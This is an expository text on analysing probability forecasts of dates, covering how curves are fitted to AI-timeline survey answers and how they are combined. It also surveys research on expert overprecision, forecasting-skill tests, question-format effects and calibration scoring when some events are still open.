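In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that this rule works badly in the tails. A curve can overshoot a stated 90% by at most 10 points, because it can't go above 100%. The penalty is at most 0.1² = 0.01, even if the curve reaches 100% a century too soon. Fitting the other two answers exactly and accepting this penalty often gives a smaller total penalty than compromising among all three.

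Adamczewski found that in the worst fits, the curve went close to two answers and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the median. One respondent had given 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, removing nearly all of the respondent's 1 in 10 chance of a longer wait. By Adamczewski's calculation, this multiplied the respondent's odds by 777. He judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, though the median fit was acceptable.

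He recommends log loss instead:

−sum of [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

As q approaches 100%, ln(1 − q) falls without limit, so log loss heavily penalises a curve that turns a stated 90% into near certainty. Moving 90% to 99.98% raises the loss by 0.527 above its minimum, while moving 50% to 59.98% raises it by 0.020. Log loss therefore penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily, whereas squared error penalises both equally. With log loss, the extreme misses disappeared, though a gamma curve still couldn't pass through all three answers.

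Interpolation solves that problem with a more flexible curve that passes through every point. Adamczewski used MakeDistribution, a tool he developed. Its mathematical details are proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it draws the curve between the points or extends it beyond them, but he published the fitted curves and the rest of his code. The repository, *espai* by tadamcz, lets users switch between gamma, Weibull and interpolated curves, and choose among several loss functions and ways of combining results across people.

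The software package *distfromq* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) is an open alternative. It joins the stated quantiles with a smooth curve that never falls, then attaches tails from a standard family of distributions. Interpolation makes the curve match the assessor's answers, but the analyst still chooses the tails.

Adamczewski has an interest in promoting his own tool, but he reports that it made very little difference to the survey's combined results. Changing the loss function had hardly any effect either. He suggests that this is because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. Averaging explains part of it. If 15% of the curves are 10 points too high at some date, the average is only 1.5 points too high, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. An error of 1.5 points is small when the average is 50%, but it would matter to someone using the curve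 for next year, when the probability may be only a few percent. A poor fit also matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular expert believes.

Respondents in the 2023 survey never saw the fitted curves, so the person whose 90% had become 99.98% had no chance to object.

Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" as the year for a stated probability. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number didn't affect the results. This is unsurprising with a gamma curve. If someone gives 10% within 10 years, 50% within 50, and "never" for 90%, a curve through the first two answers is practically at 100% after a few centuries. It therefore misses the third answer by 10 points whether the analyst enters a million years or a hundred million. The fitted curve implies that the event is certain to happen eventually, although the respondent meant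 that it had at least a 10% chance of never happening.

### Combining several people's curves

An organiser can combine individual curves into one group curve in several ways, and these can give very different dates. Suppose the imaginary assessor has a colleague who expects every wait to be four times as long, and so gives 10% by 2046, 50% by 2106 and 90% by 2226.

The organiser can average the two forecasters' probabilities that the event will happen by each year. One gives 50% by 2046 and the other gives 10%, so the average is 30%. The average of their smooth curves reaches 50% in 2063. Alternatively, the organiser can average the years in which their curves reach each probability. Their medians are 2046 and 2106, so the group's median is 2076, thirteen years later than with the first method.

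A third method averages odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 2046, her odds are 1 and his are 1/9, so the geometric mean is

√(1 × 1/9) = 1/3

Odds of 1/3 correspond to a probability of 25%, slightly below the ordinary average of 30%. The methods differ much more in the tails:

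| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 2031 | 2046 | 2076 |
| Colleague | 2046 | 2106 | 2226 |
| Mean of probabilities | 2034 | 2063 | 2179 |
| Mean of years | 2038–39 | 2076 | 2151 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2036 | 2063 | 2107 |

In 2107 the colleague still gives the event an even chance, but the geometric mean of odds is already 90% because the assessor is almost 99% sure and her extreme odds outweigh his moderate ones. This sensitivity to extreme odds is the main argument for the method. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and the other lowers his forecast from 1% to 0.1%. The ordinary average hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the sceptic has good reasons for saying 0.1%. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, many such extreme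 figures probably shouldn't get the extra weight.

The method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of 0, so the product is 0 and the group's forecast is 0% whatever the others think. One answer of 100% likewise makes the forecast 100%, and if one person answers 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined. Many respondents in the 2023 survey gave such answers. Fitted curves cause the same problem, because in almost any year some of them are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. High probabilities are rounded to 1 sooner than equally extreme low ones are rounded to 0, because computers can store numbers much closer to 0 than to 1.

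An analyst can avoid the breakdown by setting limits, for instance by raising probabilities below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. But the result then depends heavily on the limits chosen. If one person says 50% and another says 0%, a lower limit of 1% gives a combined forecast of 9%, and a lower limit of 0.1% gives 3%. In the survey data, Adamczewski found that the ordinary average roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits at about 10% and 90%. He considers such limits extreme, and it would be odd to ask respondents for their 10% and 90% years and then distrust any probability beyond those levels.

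Averaging years has a similar weakness, since a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. When respondents named the year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median wait was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. Among roughly 390 respondents, three answers of "never", each entered as 100 million years, would raise the mean that far.

The median avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. Suppose a third person joins the assessor and her colleague, and expects every wait to be half as long as the assessor does. The assessor's probability is then the middle one for every year, and her year is the middle one for every probability, so the group's median curve is her curve. Adamczewski chose the median for the 2023 data partly because it gives the same result for probabilities and years. He suspected that this was a theorem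 but had not proved it. There is a short proof for an odd number of people with rising curves. The median probability for 2046 is at least 50% if most people give at least 50% by 2046, which means that most people's 50% year is 2046 or earlier. With an even number of people, the usual median averages the two middle answers, and the results can differ. For the assessor and her colleague alone, the median is 2063 if the organiser works with probabilities and 2076 if he works with years. In a large group, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference doesn't matter.

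The median can be unstable when a group splits into two nearly equal camps. If 51 people give an event almost no chance by 2100 and 50 are almost certain of it, the median is close to 0%. If one of the 51 changes sides, the median jumps to nearly 100%, while the mean moves by only about one point. All these methods count everyone equally, though an organiser could give more weight to people with better forecasting records.

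### What the choices did to the 2023 results

The survey asked about two similar events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas FAOL is about occupations. Adamczewski compared the original method with his own, which pools the answers about both events, uses interpolated curves and takes the median:

| Event | Curves | Combined by | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
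|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, squared error | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, squared error | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Interpolated | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published a slightly later median for FAOL, 2116.) The last row changes three things at once, so the table can't show which of them moved the dates. Adamczewski's separate comparisons show that the type of curve had very little effect, while the other two choices had large effects.

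The average probability of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because the respondents disagree sharply. If a quarter of them give an event almost no chance for centuries, the average can't rise above about 75% in those centuries, even if everyone else is certain. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave FAOL a very low probability, and a minority who gave high probabilities raised the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2200, the median was above the mean. For 2500, most respondents considered FAOL nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still held the mean down.

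The median therefore starts lower than the mean and finishes higher, which makes the group look more certain of the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI too, without the two clusters, and for each of the four single occupations he examined. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The mean has an advantage for long-range plans because it includes the answers of the minority who expect a very long wait. If a quarter of the experts think an event may be centuries away, a planner probably shouldn't treat it as 80% likely by 2103.

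Pooling HLMI and FAOL is also debatable. Adamczewski argues that the two are nearly the same event, so a large difference between the answers reflects the wording more than the respondents' beliefs. He also expects readers to remember only one number and to choose the one they like. Of 20 articles citing the survey, seven gave a figure for either event, and six of those gave only the earlier one, HLMI. Pooling prevents this selective use, but the resulting median of 2073 is not an answer to either question that respondents saw. The median would also depend on the share of respondents asked about each event, so Adamczewski resampled the smaller FAOL group to give both questions equal weight.

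Small changes in method can shift a median as much as the trends that readers look for. Grace and colleagues first reported a median of 2059 for HLMI from the 2022 survey, then revised it to 2060 after minor changes to their code and data cleaning. That one-year revision is as large as the shift between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL in the latest round, whose answers date from December 2024. Readers can treat the move from 2047 to 2042 as a change of opinion only if the analyses for both years used the same type of curve and combined the curves in the same way.

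### What the width of a band means

Plots of group forecasts often have a shaded band around a central curve. The band can show how uncertain each person is, how much people disagree, or how precisely the survey has measured their average, and its width can vary greatly depending on which of these it shows.

One person's uncertainty is the spread of her own curve. The imaginary assessor's 80% range of 2031 to 2076 would stay the same if nobody else took part. Disagreement is the distance between different people's curves, and it can be large even if each person feels certain. Averaging people's probabilities mixes uncertainty with disagreement. If one person is sure of 2036 and another is sure of 2076, their average curve gives a 50% chance to each of those years, just like the forecast of a single person who has no idea which of the two is right.

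For this kind of average, the two spreads add up in a simple way:

variance of the average curve = average variance of the individual curves + variance of their means

Suppose two people's curves each have a standard deviation of 5 years, one with a mean of 2040 and the other with a mean of 2060. Each mean is 10 years from 2050, so averaging their probabilities gives a curve with a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 years. If the two curves have the same shape, averaging the years at each percentile instead gives a curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of only 5 years. This curve no longer reflects their disagreement, and neither person thinks 2050 is the most likely date.

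Sampling error is how far the average might move if the organisers drew another sample of similar people. Suppose 400 people give probabilities for 2046, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is 30/√400 = 1.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points on each side. With 1,600 people it would extend only about 1.5 points, even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues' plots include such a confidence interval, which was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample and say that respondents' predictions had not converged.

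A casual reader could still mistake the narrow confidence interval for agreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues also plotted a random selection of individual curves to show some of the disagreement. Adamczewski replaced the confidence interval and the random curves with a band for the middle half of respondents. A band for the middle 95% would have covered almost the whole plot.

On his pooled curve, the group gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the group's figure is 80%, and the middle half range from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread arises because respondents saw questions with different wording and formats. Even so, the pooled curve does not show differences that would change decisions. A company that finds precautions worthwhile above a 5% chance would take them based on the group's 20%, but at least a quarter of respondents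 would advise against them based on their own figures.

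## How assessors differ

An organiser who wants a distribution over dates can ask specialists, people with good forecasting records or members of the public. Knowing the subject could bring the centre of an assessor's distribution closer to the truth, make its width more realistic or make the assessor's answers more coherent. An assessor can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

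### Experts and novices

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, measured the centres and widths of people's ranges separately. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 IT professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so a difference in age or education between the groups couldn't be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

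When the answer was a percentage, such as the share of first-year students living off campus, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but the ranges were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much.

The experts' answers were still more useful. Suppose a novice gives 2040–2080 as a 90% range for an event, an expert gives 2035–2055, and the event happens in 2030. Both ranges miss, but the novice's midpoint is off by 30 years and the expert's by 15. The scoring rule for 90% ranges deducts 1 point for each year of width and 20 for each year between the range and the actual date, so the novice loses 40 + 10 × 20 = 240 points and the expert loses 20 + 5 × 20 = 120. Halving every midpoint error and every width halves the penalty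 without changing the hit rate.

If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 44% of the time, anyone who needs true 90% ranges would have to make them about 2.8 times as wide, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

On questions about quantities, experts did have a higher hit rate, 43% against 36%. Their midpoints were again closer to the true answers, but this time their ranges were no narrower than the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the IT questions caused the difference. The true answers to those questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and students with no feel for such large numbers may not have made their ranges wide enough.

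Another 136 students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with better midpoints, but they expected those ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that anyone can immediately see how narrow a range is, while checking calibration takes many outcomes. Experts may therefore get more credit for narrow ranges than blame for wrong ones, especially if the outcomes are decades away.

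Professionals have done no better on questions from their own work. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Önkal and others in which experts made better single predictions of exchange rates than well-informed amateurs. But both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time, even for forecasts just a day or a week ahead.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a different result. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts (mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists) and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. Everyone gave a best guess and a 75% range for four figures at the end of that year. "Numerate" laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test:

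| Figure for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Median guess: experts | Median guess: all laypeople | Hit rate: experts | Hit rate: numerate laypeople | Hit rate: all laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
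| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Experts were overprecise on every question, but much less so than laypeople. One explanation is that the laypeople had no idea of the right scale. The median layperson's estimate of infections was about 250,000, roughly 25 times too low, so an ordinary margin around it would fall far short of the actual 6.4 million. The students in San Diego had the same trouble with billions. Knowledge may improve the hit rate mainly where novices don't know the answer's order of magnitude. Being good with numbers helped much less than knowing the subject. Even the numerate laypeople gave ranges that contained only 0.7 of the four outcomes on average, compared with 1.8 for the experts and the three expected of a calibrated person.

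These figures come from four questions about a single pandemic, so someone who misjudged its course was likely to miss on several at once. Recchia and colleagues also recruited the experts through social media. Only the death toll was an official count, and the other three outcomes rest on fatality rates estimated by a team at Imperial College London.

The survey also offers a little evidence on coherence. Laypeople gave Recchia and colleagues 10% fewer usable ranges than usable best guesses, while experts gave only 1% fewer. Some laypeople wrote that the instructions were hard to follow. An organiser who asks the public for distributions will therefore probably get some blank or unusable answers, and the people who give usable ones may be unusually comfortable with numbers.

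### Economists who forecast for a living

Unlike most experts, economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters regularly make probability forecasts and soon learn the outcomes. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks them to spread probability over bins for inflation, growth and other figures. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. They put too much probability in one place, but a summary of the same study in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), reports little sign of optimism.

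In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the economist Marco Del Negro examined the survey's forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. He divided each forecast's squared error by the variance of the forecaster's stated distribution, a ratio that should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. It was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, and below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, which were slightly more accurate than the forecasters expected.

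A ratio of 4 means errors are typically twice as large as the stated standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range would contain the true value about 48% of the time at a ratio of 4 and about 64% of the time at a ratio of 2. However, the ratios are imprecise. Growth forecasts were significantly overconfident only when made more than six quarters ahead, and inflation forecasts were not significantly overconfident at any horizon. The results at long horizons also depended heavily on how the analyst turned the bins into a curve.

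The two analyses seem to disagree about short forecasts because they measure different things. A forecaster can put far too much probability in one favourite bin and still have a large variance if the rest lies far away, so the middle and tails of an assessor's distribution may need separate corrections. The data extend only to two years, so they can't show whether overconfidence keeps growing out to twenty.

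The economists also differed widely. For most of the period, some stated standard deviations below 1 percentage point for next year's growth, while others often stated more than 2. These differences were larger than any change in the average over four decades, including the doubling in 2020. Economists who stated low uncertainty tended to keep doing so. If a few of them leave a small panel, its combined forecast can look less certain even though nobody has changed their mind.

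### Measuring forecasting skill

A tournament can identify good forecasters, but it takes months. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a one-hour test that they say explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide variety of questions, a correlation of about 0.87. For each item, test takers give five quantiles of a future quantity, in increasing order. This format ranked forecasters more reliably than bins did.

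Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, modelled the answers of 1,194 people to 32 such items about finance, politics, technology and energy. The first step is to put petrol prices and percentages on the same scale:

Y = (forecast − outcome) / historical standard deviation

If the price of petrol has historically varied with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and someone's median is 50 cents above the eventual price, Y is 1. Every item has a typical pattern of Y across the five quantiles, and people's answers scatter around it. The model gives each person a single ability score θ, which determines how widely they scatter:

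spread = σ / exp(aθ)

Here σ is the item's difficulty and a is how strongly the item separates good forecasters from bad ones. On an item with a = 1, the forecasts of a person one standard deviation above average in ability scatter 37% as widely as the average person's (1/e ≈ 0.37). The forecasts of someone one standard deviation below average scatter 2.7 times as widely. Setti and colleagues found that the items behaved fairly consistently between the first and last rounds of the study, which were more than a month apart.

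A single score, θ, may not distinguish an assessor whose date ranges are in the wrong place from one whose ranges are the wrong width, because both can scatter widely. The typical pattern also comes from the participants' own answers, so if most of them give ranges that are too narrow, the model will treat narrow ranges as normal and an overprecise person could score well. An organiser can guard against this by also calculating hit rates or using a proper scoring rule.

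Forecasting skill is partly general reasoning. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future* with the same title as the paper, reports that good forecasting is associated with three abilities, beyond what intelligence and skill with numbers explain: continuing a pattern, reasoning about probabilities and applying decision rules. The post also notes that the test is especially good at identifying the worst forecasters. An organiser could therefore use it to decide whom to leave out, but it would help less in choosing among the best.

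Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), a talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, adds calibration, coherence and a habit of revising in small steps as predictors, but ranks past accuracy above them all. An incoherent set of dates therefore makes the analyst's work harder and also suggests that the assessor may be less accurate.

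This evidence all concerns questions that resolve soon. In the study that Setti and colleagues used, the final round took place a month before the outcomes were known. Continuing a pattern works well for forecasting next month's petrol price, but it may work poorly for an invention that would break the pattern.

### Practice and feedback

Practice can reduce overconfidence if the feedback is quick and clear. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research on bridge players and weather forecasters, who find out within hours or days whether they were right, and notes that people rarely get such feedback in life. Even when they do, they may not adjust enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes experiments in which Mannes and Moore could counteract overprecision only by making people's errors look 2.5 times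 as large as they were.

Training may help as well. McKenzie and colleagues mention a 1982 study of auditors whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time, which is very good. Their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. The auditors had received detailed instruction in probability distributions and could revise their answers after consulting the researchers. The study had no comparison group of novices, so the instruction, the revisions or the auditors' experience could explain the result.

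An assessor can practise on questions that resolve next month, which would teach her what a 10% chance feels like but not how wide a range should be when the event is twenty years away. She would have to wait until the 2040s for her first useful feedback on that.

An organiser can correct each assessor individually, for example by doubling ranges that have tended to be half as wide as they should be, but this works only if overprecision is a stable trait. Li (2024) compared people's confidence when they forecast baseball, solved visual puzzles and guessed weights, and followed up with them ten months later. Overprecision might be stable across such tasks, but it depended on how the researcher elicited it, and different measures agreed less than they should have. A correction calculated from the probabilities someone assigns to bins may therefore be wrong for the quantiles she gives.

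### Who is most sensitive to the format

Changing the format of a question can alter the answer most when the assessor has no firm opinion. The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters for the chances of various catastrophes by 2100, and an accompanying survey asked the public about human extinction. According to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave risks six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. A gap that large would turn a 5% risk into 1 in 20 million.

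Commenters offered two explanations. One was that people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events such as elections, where both sides have a real chance. The other was that the example probabilities shown to respondents, many of them very low, could have pulled the answers down. One commenter proposed rerunning the survey with different examples to find out which explanation was right.

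An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the team was surprised by the size of the effect. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it, and a smaller effect could still be huge. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and a thousandfold reduction would make that 1 in 100,000. The format can also influence people who are experienced with numbers, as the slider experiment with academic researchers showed.

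For dates, the danger is greatest in the first few years of the curve, where the probabilities are small. The imaginary assessor's smooth curve gives the event about a 1.2% chance by 2027, or 1 in 80. If an interviewer asked a layperson about the same year, the answer might depend more on whether the form said "__%" or "1 in __" than on anything the layperson knows about the event.

### Online and in-person interviews

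An interviewer can notice confusion and ask about it, but a web form accepts whatever the assessor types. In *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters. They asked students at the University of Massachusetts for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 20 quantities that could soon be checked, such as the wait for a lift in the university library at a certain time. The questions were about campus life and popular culture, so the students could stand in for experts. Thirty-nine students met a trained interviewer, who asked for the extremes first and had them describe what could push the outcome beyond their limits. Another 34 completed an online version with a graph they could adjust.

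The online and in-person versions gave nearly identical results on the questions Baker and colleagues could compare. The truth fell outside the 90% ranges 51% of the time online and 55% in person. The ranges were about equally wide relative to the medians, and neither group was more accurate overall. A typical interview took 90 minutes and a typical online session 36, but the extra time and probing questions don't seem to have improved the estimates.

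But the comparison covers only 7 of the 20 questions. Baker and colleagues excluded eight because the true answer lay outside the range the online graph initially showed. Students could extend this range, but many stayed close to it, and their answers were much less accurate. For four of these questions, the graph also used unsuitable units. The researchers excluded two more questions because the software malfunctioned, one because its wording differed between the versions, and two because they never obtained the true answer.

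Leaving out the eight questions makes the online version look better than it was. The researchers could spot the misleading graphs only because they learned the answers soon afterwards. In a survey about the 2050s, nobody would know that the axis stopped too early, and the results would include the distorted answers. It is fairer to conclude that an online survey can match an interview if its designers choose a good scale. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking assessors for their own low and high values, then drawing the axis around them. They also recommend checking answers while the survey is running, so that the organisers can correct a question and ask it again of people who misunderstood it.

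### Language models as assessors

Organisers can also put these questions to a language model, which can answer many of them without fatigue. According to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated benchmark, ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters and the public. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. But the benchmark scores the probabilities of single events, and a model could do well on those while giving date ranges that are far too narrow.

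Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, set out to compare whole distributions from people and models. The measure is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a distribution's values from its centre. A model is overprecise if its distribution has a smaller deviation than the true one. This test is lenient because a model that is uncertain about the centre could match the true width exactly and still be too confident, as with the commuting times in Philadelphia.

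## Checking calibration before every event has happened

A check of calibration needs many events, and the result can be badly misleading if some of them have not happened yet.

### When every date is known

The simplest check is the hit rate of a forecaster's ranges, but it can miss a serious bias. Suppose many independent events all follow the imaginary assessor's smooth curve, and three colleagues forecast them too. The first has the same median as the assessor, but an 80% range half as wide, from 2036 to 2058. The second expects every wait to be half as long as she does, and the third expects twice as long. The third colleague's hit rate is 76%, which looks fine for 80% ranges, even though almost all his misses are events that happened before his range began.

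The test for an even spread, from the first section, reveals this. Statisticians call the value it uses for each event, F at the date when the event happened, the probability integral transform. For an event in 2040, the assessor's transform is 34%. A calibrated forecaster's transforms form a flat histogram, but the colleagues' transforms do not:

| Forecaster | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% | Hit rate of 80% ranges |
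|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Range too narrow | 33% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 48% |
| Dates too early | 8% | 10% | 12% | 17% | 53% | 56% |
| Dates too late | 43% | 29% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 76% |

Ranges that are too narrow give the histogram a U shape, because too many events fall in the tails of the forecaster's distributions. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a slope means a systematic bias, according to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). If the forecaster's dates are too early, the transforms pile up on the right, because the curve has nearly reached 100% by the time the event happens. With only 20 events, each fifth of the histogram should contain four, give or take about two, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's histogram will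 look uneven.

### Scoring a whole curve

A histogram cannot rank forecasters who are all calibrated but differ in how much they know. Proper scoring rules can, and two of them are common for whole distributions. If an event happens T years after the forecast, the logarithmic score is

penalty = −ln f(T)

where f is the forecaster's density. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative curve:

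penalty = ∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ᵀ^∞ [1 − F(t)]² dt

The first integral penalises probability placed before the actual date, and the second penalises probability placed after it. The result is in years. For a forecaster who names a single date with certainty, it equals the number of years by which that date is wrong.

Suppose the event happens in 2040, 14 years after the assessor's forecast. The first integral is 0.5 and the second is 4.6, so her CRPS is 5.1 years. If she had simply named 2046, it would have been 6. Her density in 2040 is 2.6% a year, which gives a logarithmic score of −ln 0.026, or about 3.6. The table compares her with the more certain assessor from the beginning, who gave 1% by 2031 and 99% by 2061, assuming that his distribution is a bell curve:

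| Event happens in | Log score: assessor | Log score: more certain assessor | CRPS: assessor | CRPS: more certain assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 2070 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 20.4 |

He scores better if the event comes in 2040 and much worse if it comes in 2070. His disadvantage in 2070 is about twelve times his advantage in 2040 under the logarithmic score and about four times under the CRPS, so the logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. The logarithmic score also depends entirely on the density at one date, and if the assessor has answered only three questions, that density comes largely from the curve the analyst chose.

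The CRPS can be infinite when a forecast gives some probability to "never". *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) calls the score strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and such a forecast doesn't have one. If the assessor gives 4% to "never", 1 − F(t) never falls below 0.04, so every further year adds at least 0.0016 to her penalty. The checker therefore has to stop the integral at some date.

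A good score doesn't prove that a forecaster is calibrated, because a biased forecaster can outscore a calibrated one who knows less. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products that failed after six months on average. A calibrated forecaster who knew only the overall distribution of lifetimes had an average CRPS of 1.37 months, where lower is better. Another calibrated forecaster, who knew most of what determined each product's lifetime, scored 0.50. Two others had the same knowledge but misjudged the remaining wait. The one who halved it scored 0.58, and the one who tripled it scored 1.00. The simulation also tested an improper rule that rewards forecasters in proportion to the probability density they gave the actual date. Under that rule, the forecaster who halved the wait ranked first, ahead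 of the calibrated forecaster with the same knowledge.

### Why the first events to happen mislead

Suppose 100 independent events follow the assessor's curve exactly, and a checker looks at them in 2036. About 23 have happened, all in the earliest 23% of her distribution. They took five and a half years on average, while her median for each was 20 years. A checker who used only these events would conclude that her dates were far too late, although all her probabilities were right.

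Yes-or-no questions with deadlines have the same problem. A question about whether something will happen by 2046 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve as "no" until 2046. Of 100 such questions about the assessor's events, 23 would have resolved by 2036, all of them as "yes", although she gave each only a 49% chance of "yes".

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he counted only the questions that had resolved, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had said, and this error disappeared only once every deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved questions on Metaculus, with 435,259 forecasts. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still in the future when he collected the data in August 2024, but including them raised the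 frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for this bias. But the remedy can mean a long wait. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. One struck in 2019 in an area where the chance was below 10%, but the whole set can't be checked fairly until 2038. Lehmann notes that if the survey had published a probability for each year, anyone could work out what it had predicted up to today. A full distribution over dates already includes these yearly probabilities.

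### Including the events that are still open

The easiest correction is to pick a checking date and, for every event on the list, compare F at that date with whether the event has happened. The assessor's curve predicts that 23 of 100 events will have happened by 2036, and about 23 have. Chance alone could produce a count from about 15 to 32, so a checker would need a count outside that range to doubt her.

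If she gave different events different probabilities, the checker can group the events by probability and compare the predicted and actual numbers in each group. Haider and colleagues did this for patients in one of their data sets at about one year. One model passed easily, while another was so far off that chance could hardly explain the gap. Calibration can vary with the horizon, so a checker should try several dates.

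Scores for whole curves need a rule for events that are still open. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive such rules from one principle: cut off the forecast in the same way as the observation, then score what is left. After c years, the logarithmic score becomes

penalty = −ln f(T) if the event happened after T years

penalty = −ln[1 − F(c)] if it is still open

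The assessor had given a 76.6% chance that an event would still be open after ten years, so each open event costs her −ln 0.766, or about 0.27. These are the average penalties that she and two of her colleagues should expect in 2036:

| Forecaster | Only the events that have happened | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 3.73 | 1.08 |
| Waits half as long | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| Waits twice as long | 4.58 | 1.15 |

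The colleague whose dates are too early wins if the checker ignores open events, and comes last if the checker includes them.

For the CRPS, the checker stops the integral at c:

penalty = ∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ᵀᶜ [1 − F(t)]² dt if the event happened after T years

penalty = ∫₀ᶜ F(t)² dt if it is still open

In the 2036 check, the assessor's penalty is 0.16 years for an open event and 3.5 years for one that happened after five years. Stopping at c also prevents the infinite penalty for "never".

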